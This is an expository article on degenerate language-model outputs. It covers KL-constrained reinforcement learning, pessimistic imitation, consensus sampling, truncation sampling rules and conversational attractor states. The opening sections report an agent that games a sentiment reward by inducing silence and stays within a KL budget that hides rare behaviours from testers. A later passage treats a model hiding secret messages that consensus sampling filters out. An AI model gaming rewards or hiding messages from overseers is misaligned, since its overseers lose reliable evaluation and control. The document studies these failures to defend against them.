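Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral's base model, an open model with no preference tuning, played the student. After each of the student's replies, a separate program scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The same Mixtral model was the policy that the agent had to stay close to.

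The researchers first tried the usual penalty on divergence at each token, but they couldn't find a setting that worked. Either the agent ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy, or the penalty kept it from learning anything. They therefore built the agent so that its divergence over a whole conversation couldn't exceed 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also replied with silence, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which scores 0.5. If a silent exchange took eight tokens and a spoken one took 40, a conversation would have room for 32 silent exchanges worth 16 points, but only six spoken ones worth at most six points. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. Ten nats were too few to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the agent still used most of them to make empty replies common.

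In both cases, most of the agent's divergence from the base model came early. After a few empty turns, the base model assigned a high probability to more of them, so further silence added almost no divergence. Repetition loops reinforce themselves in the same way, but here the agent diverged from the base model to enter the loop because the loop earned reward.

If an agent always does something that the base model does with probability $p$, its KL divergence from the base model can be as low as $\ln(1/p)$ nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows an agent to always show a behavior that the base model shows in one of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, conversations. With a limit of 20 nats, the behavior can be as rare as one in 485 million. Testers who simply sample from the base model would almost never see such behavior and could easily conclude that the model was safe.

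The total budget matters more than the budget per token, because the agent uses budget on a switch only once and benefits from it for the rest of the conversation. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total budgets the same, the budget per token halved. Yet the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a total budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A fixed limit per token would have given the longer conversations twice the total budget, allowing an even more unusual switch.

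GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's transcript better than the agent's in 84.7% of comparisons when the agent had a budget of 10 nats, and in 88.7% when it had 20 nats. So the agent got worse as its budget grew, although the silence itself was hardly dangerous.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can redirect a language model toward simple behavior while diverging little from the original model. But the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure they predict.

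It is also unclear whether the base model's prediction of silence was wrong. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who keeps saying nothing after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This is a reasonable guess, but they had no way to check it against Mixtral's training data. Web pages can contain transcripts with missing text, so the silence might be a predictable but irrelevant pattern that the model learned correctly. In that case, an agent could fall silent while staying close to even a perfect model of the data, and developers would have to remove the broken transcripts or choose a better policy to imitate.

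### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed earlier in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). The pessimistic imitator keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks the person what to do.

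Suppose three equally plausible models predict how a teacher will respond to a student:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | | 0.14 |

An agent held close to the average could often choose silence, since the average gives silence a probability of 3%, but one held close to the pessimistic imitator can't, because two of the models give silence a probability of zero.

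If one of the plausible models is exactly right about the person, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. This solves the problem with the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

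The imitator must keep the correct model among those it considers. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The chance that it ever drops the correct model is at most $\alpha$ divided by that model's starting weight. If the correct model starts with a weight of one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a billion, this chance is at most 0.1%. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer, but the imitator then considers more models and asks for help more often.

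Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on an invented travel agency with three clients. An experienced agent chooses restaurant features for each client at random, with probabilities that suit the client's tastes, and clients quit if the choices clearly stop fitting. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 would include a client's request, it asked for help an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

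The theoretical limit on asking is far weaker. It applies to the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $w$ is the correct model's starting weight. The sum is finite, so requests must eventually become rare. But if all the models in the travel example start with equal weights, the limit on the sum is about $2\times10^{50}$, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than anyone could run it.

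The method also requires the correct model to be among those considered, which is unrealistic when modeling a human being. Choosing $\alpha$ well requires an estimate of that model's starting weight, which nobody can know exactly. No one knows how to compute a faithful version of the imitator for language models, and published tests of KL limits based on one are hard to find. Training several models and using the lowest probability any of them assigns to each action might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. Models trained on similar web text could all make the same error, such as assigning a small probability to silence.

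Other research supports asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that the agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

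Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In their example, an agent faces two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and can't tell which is which without trying one. Their agent therefore asks a mentor for help in situations unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. They prove that its average reward approaches the mentor's and its rate of asking falls to zero, even when mistakes are irreversible and no situation repeats exactly.

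This guarantee needs a reliable measure of which situations are similar, and progress can be slow. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Cutting the bound on the average shortfall to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps when $n=1$ and $10^{22}$ times as many when $n=10$. Practical agents would need a much simpler description of their situation than the raw text or video they receive.

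### Caution without a perfect imitator

Another approach is to make the reward model cautious instead of the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model that errs toward low scores, so that an agent has less to gain from exploiting its mistakes. With an ordinary reward model, agents trained under a KL penalty performed much better than those trained without one. With the pessimistic reward model, agents did better without the penalty, even though they moved far from the reference model. So moving away from it isn't necessarily harmful. But these results measure how often people or models would prefer one policy's responses to another's, so they can't rule out rare disasters.

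Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a method that is closer to pessimistic imitation and that developers could run today. It uses $k$ models, of which at least $s$ should be safe, though nobody needs to know which ones. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output $y$ from it, and sorts the probabilities that all the models give this output from lowest to highest. It accepts the output with probability

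$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

If it rejects the output, it tries again, up to $R$ times in total, and then declines to answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third hides secret messages in its text. If the third model is 10,000 times as likely as each of the others to write a certain text, the algorithm accepts that text about once in every 3,300 times it is drawn. If the three models' probabilities of writing the text are instead in the ratio 0.8 to 1 to 1.2, the algorithm accepts it 90% of the time. The algorithm can therefore filter out hidden messages that no reader could detect.

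Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. If each of those models produces an unsafe output once in a million times and $R$ is 100, the risk is at most one in 10,000 per prompt. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and excludes models that appear unsafe for the task.

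The method depends on how much the safe models' outputs overlap, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little. Their experiments used artificial distributions and images. Long answers are especially difficult because each model spreads its probability over many different wordings.

Consensus can favor degenerate outputs because models may overlap more on short, standard responses than on good answers. Suppose three models each give the same refusal a probability of 1%, while their good answers overlap by only 0.1% in total. With $R=100$, the algorithm abstains 33% of the time, returns the refusal 61% of the time, and gives a good answer only 6% of the time, even though each model on its own might give one 99% of the time. Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing overlap by changing how models generate outputs, but mostly leave this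 to future research.

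## How much a better sampling rule can repair

Changing the sampling rule is the easiest remedy for degenerate output because it leaves the model as it is. Plain sampling already avoids the mode on long texts, but over many steps it is likely to draw a few tokens that make no sense. Truncation sampling can prevent this, but it is hard to know where to set the cutoff.

### Three places to cut

*Top-k sampling* keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed *min-p sampling*, which keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as probable as the top one. All three rules then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Here they are applied to one of the paper's examples:

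| Next token | Model | Top-k, $k=4$ | Nucleus, $p=0.9$ | Min-p, fraction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 87.0% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Second | 7% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Third | 3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Fourth | 2% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All others | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Min-p is the strictest here because its threshold is 8%, a tenth of the top token's probability. It is the most lenient when the probability is spread evenly over many tokens. If 1,000 tokens were equally likely, top-k would keep four of them, nucleus sampling 900 and min-p all of them.

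The difference matters most at high temperatures. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the model has to complete a sentence about what is refracted, reflected and dispersed to make a rainbow. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, but a temperature of 3 lowers this to 34.4% and spreads the rest over many tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps 90% of that flattened distribution, so it picks "light" only 38% of the time. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

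Unlike locally typical sampling, which sometimes removes the most probable token, these rules always keep it. They make samples more like the mode and rely on the model's top choices being good.

### Truncation as undoing smoothing

If the model's probabilities are good, it seems odd that throwing some of them away should help. Hewitt, in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explains this by the way training teaches models to hedge. The training penalty for a token is its surprisal, which grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches zero. Unless a model is certain that a word can't come next, it does best to give that word a little probability. The result is roughly a mixture:

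$$p_{\text{model}}=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{true}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{smooth}}$$

where $p_{\text{smooth}}$ is spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. With $\lambda=0.01$ and 50,000 tokens, each impossible token gets a probability of one in five million from smoothing. That is harmless for any single token, but together they come up once in every 100 draws. The aim of truncation is then to recover the tokens that have some probability under $p_{\text{true}}$.

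It follows that a sampling rule shouldn't remove a token with a fairly high probability, since smoothing alone could hardly have made it that probable. The probability threshold for removing tokens should also be lower when the model's distribution is spread out, because good options then have low probabilities too. Nucleus sampling breaks the first of these principles. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of more than 95%, so nucleus sampling with $p=0.95$ removes "was" and every other continuation. It also removes everything except "Trump" after "Donald".

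Hewitt's alternative, *eta-sampling*, keeps tokens with a probability above

$$\eta=\min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-H_t}\right)$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution in nats. With $\epsilon=0.001$, it would keep all five of the listed tokens in the table. For 1,000 equally likely tokens, the threshold falls to about 0.00003, so it would keep them all.

Human raters found long GPT-2 texts generated with eta-sampling more plausible than those generated with nucleus sampling, and a second study confirmed this. Raters still preferred human text to both. An automatic measure of quality and variety barely distinguished the truncation methods from one another.

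Heavy truncation can also trap a model in a loop. Plain sampling leaves a small chance of escape at every step of a loop, but nucleus sampling with $p=0.95$ removes that chance whenever the repeating token has a probability of at least 95%. When Hewitt put artificial repetition into prompts, eta-sampling broke out of it more often than nucleus sampling.

Truncation can remove some low-entropy distractors. For the headline about bombs in Thailand, the empty line had a probability of 1 in 2,700, so min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would rule it out if any first word had a probability above 0.37%. A refusal is harder to remove this way because it can begin with a common word, such as "I", that also begins many good answers.

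### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported large gains for min-p at high temperatures. On grade-school math with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, min-p and nucleus sampling scored about the same at a temperature of 0.7 (35.2% and 36.1%). At 1.5, min-p solved 18.4% of the problems and nucleus sampling 0.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, guessing would score 25%. At a temperature of 3, min-p scored 24.6% on it, while nucleus sampling fell to 0.5%. Min-p kept the model coherent enough to answer, which is useful, but there is no sign that it preserved any knowledge of science.

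The min-p paper earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, then reanalyzed its evidence and concluded that min-p is no better than the older rules. Their most serious objection is that the original analysis of the human ratings left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of all the data, and pooled the remaining settings into a single test. One of those settings was nucleus sampling with $p=0.1$, which allows so little variety that it considerably lowered the average for nucleus sampling.

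Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 tests on the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests. This rules out the claim that min-p wins consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, usually by a small margin. It might have a slight advantage, or its stories might just have happened to be better, since raters read only three for each setting.

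The other main disagreement is about tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models on grade-school math at 31 temperatures, and compared each rule's best result over the same number of settings. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post that the rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions, and that nucleus sampling did better for the other three. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p did better on two Gemma models.

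These results are consistent with the original math scores. Someone who can choose the temperature will choose a low one for math. Truncation hardly matters at low temperatures, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that the rules perform alike there. Ding, Li and colleagues report in *Min-k Sampling* that all three rules depend heavily on the temperature. The practical question is whether anyone should use a temperature at which min-p has a clear advantage.

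In reply to the criticism, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They also ran a second human study, with complete stories instead of short excerpts, and say that it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree. In the same data, min-p led in some high-temperature settings, but its own scores for quality and diversity were higher at lower temperatures, where it had no lead. If that holds up, min-p makes a high temperature less harmful but gives little reason to use one. Schaeffer and colleagues say that more research is needed to establish that all the rules perform about equally when tuned equally.

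### When no cutoff is right

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a good enough threshold could separate real options from noise, as Hewitt's account implies, and found that the two are often mixed together. In the paper's terms, a model fails in *order calibration* if it ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones, and in *shape calibration* if it puts too much probability on a few valid tokens and too much on the long tail.

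To test whether a model ranks valid next tokens above invalid ones, researchers took many possible next tokens at the same point in a text, let the model finish each version greedily, and had another model judge whether the result was valid. In a story by a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, valid tokens still appeared very far down the ranking, mixed with invalid ones. A strict cutoff therefore excluded many valid continuations, while a loose one admitted many invalid ones. Larger models did only slightly better. When four-fifths of the kept tokens had to be valid, only a small share of the valid continuations remained at every model size.

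Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that such losses multiply. If a rule must exclude 10% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the valid texts remain reachable. However, their measure gives equal weight to every token a rule keeps, even one the model would almost never draw. Real samplers use the model's probabilities, so a loose cutoff does less damage than these figures suggest.

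A more direct test restricted the first two steps to tokens judged valid, then sampled normally. This raised the variety of meaning in the outputs to 0.40 on an embedding-based scale. Top-k reached 0.33, min-p 0.29 and nucleus sampling 0.25 when each was tuned for the most variety with at least 80% valid outputs. Sampling without truncation also scored 0.25. Scores varied between prompts by about 0.15 either way, but the model's distribution evidently contained good alternatives that a sampler could use if it could identify valid tokens.

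Even when a model ranks every valid token above every invalid one, the shape of its distribution can force a trade-off between validity and variety. Suppose exactly two tokens are valid at each step, and every token is a tenth as likely as the one ranked above it. The valid tokens then have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09, and the invalid ones share 0.01. After ten steps, 90% of outputs are still valid, but the model produces only as much variety as if it chose evenly among 21 of the 1,024 valid outputs. Raising the temperature would add variety but also make errors more common. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, a model whose outputs are almost all valid loses at least about half of the possible variety at every step that offers a choice.

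They checked this on tasks where they could list every valid answer. When a model had to name a random US state, they gave one cutoff rule the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were. The rule reached full validity and full diversity, so the model had ranked the valid tokens first, and the ordinary rules failed because they cut off the ranking in the wrong place. With random digits, even this rule fell short, so the model's ranking was wrong as well.

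The measure of diversity is based on the assumption that every valid answer should be equally likely. That makes sense for random digits, but for states it requires a model to name Wyoming as often as California, which a faithful model of human writing wouldn't do. Some of what Banayeeanzade and colleagues call miscalibration may therefore accurately reflect what people write. No cutoff can separate this from real miscalibration, so users who want an even spread need another method, such as a checker for valid answers or, as in verbalized sampling, a request for several answers at once.

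### Reward against likelihood in tuned models

Truncation makes text more probable, which needn't mean better text after preference tuning. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, take the logarithm of the formula for the best possible tuned model:

$$\log p^*(y)=\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z$$

In a large collection of samples from the tuned model, the left side averages close to a constant, the negative of the model's entropy, so the averages of the first two terms on the right must also add up to roughly a constant. Tan and colleagues conclude that a collection with a higher average reward will have a lower average probability under the reference model, and that users can pick a point on this trade-off by choosing a sampling rule.

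Researchers tested a tuned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using 25 combinations of sampling rule and temperature. For each combination, they drew 2,000 answers and resampled them into many larger collections, with a correction meant to restore the tuned model's own distribution. Among single answers, more probable ones tended to earn higher rewards (correlation 0.38), but collections with higher average log-probability tended to have lower average reward (correlation −0.93). Settings that produced more probable text overall earned less reward, and higher temperatures gave lower probabilities and higher rewards.

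The theory explains less of this than Tan and colleagues suggest. If many collections are drawn independently from the same distribution, their averages have exactly the same correlation as the single answers. A reversal from positive to negative must therefore come from differences between the 25 settings that the correction didn't remove. One comparison also goes against the trend, because nucleus sampling with $p=0.95$ truncates less than with $p=0.90$ and so should have received more reward, but it received less.

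The results give some reason to doubt that more truncation always improves a tuned model, at least when its reward model scores the outputs. They don't mean that users should simply raise the temperature, because ordinary sampling has no correction step and high temperatures eventually produce nonsense.

### When copies of a model talk to each other

In the cases so far, ordinary samples were mostly sound, and the task was to add variety or remove errors without losing quality. In some settings, ordinary samples are degenerate too. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes the finding that more than 90% of open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges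 of symbols with a tiny vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An *attractor* is a state that a changing system settles into from many starting points.

These were typical conversations between two copies of Claude, not the result of a search for the most probable one, and they were of little use to anyone who wanted a discussion.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the same spiritual bliss state in seven models. They ran five conversations per model, in which two copies of the model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!", with no task and a prompt that left them free to explore. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the stages of each conversation into six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases in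 the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

The state therefore occurs in models from more than one developer, and models from the same developer can differ. But five conversations per model is a small sample, and they all used the same open-ended prompt, which may have encouraged this kind of talk. After these conversations, most of the models responded safely to harmful requests more often. The spiritual content may not have been the reason, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's model safer.

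Ko and Geiping had two agents debate each of 20 controversial social and policy topics for 20 turns, with one arguing for and the other against. The agents were either copies of the same model or two different models. To compare styles across topics, the researchers computed an embedding of each message and subtracted the average for its topic. In conversations between copies, each model's messages drifted toward a region of the embedding space specific to that model. Claude Haiku, for example, increasingly commented on the conversation itself.

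Ko and Geiping's separation score divides the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final messages. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and they treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. That threshold is too low because the score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance between two groups equals the squared distance between their centers plus the spreads of both groups. Two groups with the same center and equal spreads would therefore score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Better evidence of separation is that repeated runs ended in similar regions and that the models' paths still separated in a version without assigned sides.

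When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way toward its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation.

### Small tendencies, reflected back

A proposed explanation, which Ko and Geiping credit to the writer Scott Alexander, is that each copy matches its partner's tone and slightly strengthens it. When a model replies a little more warmly than the message it answers, the extra warmth has almost no effect on a short chat with a person, who soon changes the subject. But another copy of the model also replies a little more warmly, so the warmth builds with each turn.

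This could happen in two ways. Suppose each reply keeps 90% of the warmth in the previous message and adds one unit. Starting from one unit, warmth reaches about 9.6 units by the 30th message and levels off at 10. If each reply instead kept 110%, warmth would pass 160 units by the 30th message and keep growing. Only the second case is strictly amplification, but the first is enough to turn a slight tendency into a strong and stable pattern.

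The debates support the idea that models reflect each other, since the models took on their partners' habits, including flattery. They give less support to amplification. When Ko and Geiping assigned no sides and asked the models after every turn how far they agreed with the statement under debate, each model settled at its own level of agreement without becoming steadily more extreme. That looks more like the 90% case, though opinions may behave differently from warmth. Neither study tested the mechanism directly, which could be done by making one mid-conversation message much warmer or colder and measuring whether the change fades or grows over the following turns.

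Even a single model can get caught in such a pattern when it works on its own output. According to Ko and Geiping, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase the result. The texts settled into a cycle of two versions, each a paraphrase of the other. If a model always picks the most probable paraphrase of limited length, the texts must eventually repeat, because there are only finitely many of them and the same input always gives the same output. But that cycle could be thousands of versions long. Wang and colleagues attribute the short cycles to next-token prediction reinforcing itself. If two wordings are the most probable ways for the model to express an idea, each is a likely paraphrase of the other.

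A higher temperature might interrupt such a cycle, but the model would still be most likely to return to the same two wordings. Changing the prompt can matter more. Ko and Geiping cite later work in which the prompt's wording strongly influenced whether repeated rewriting settled down or kept producing new text.
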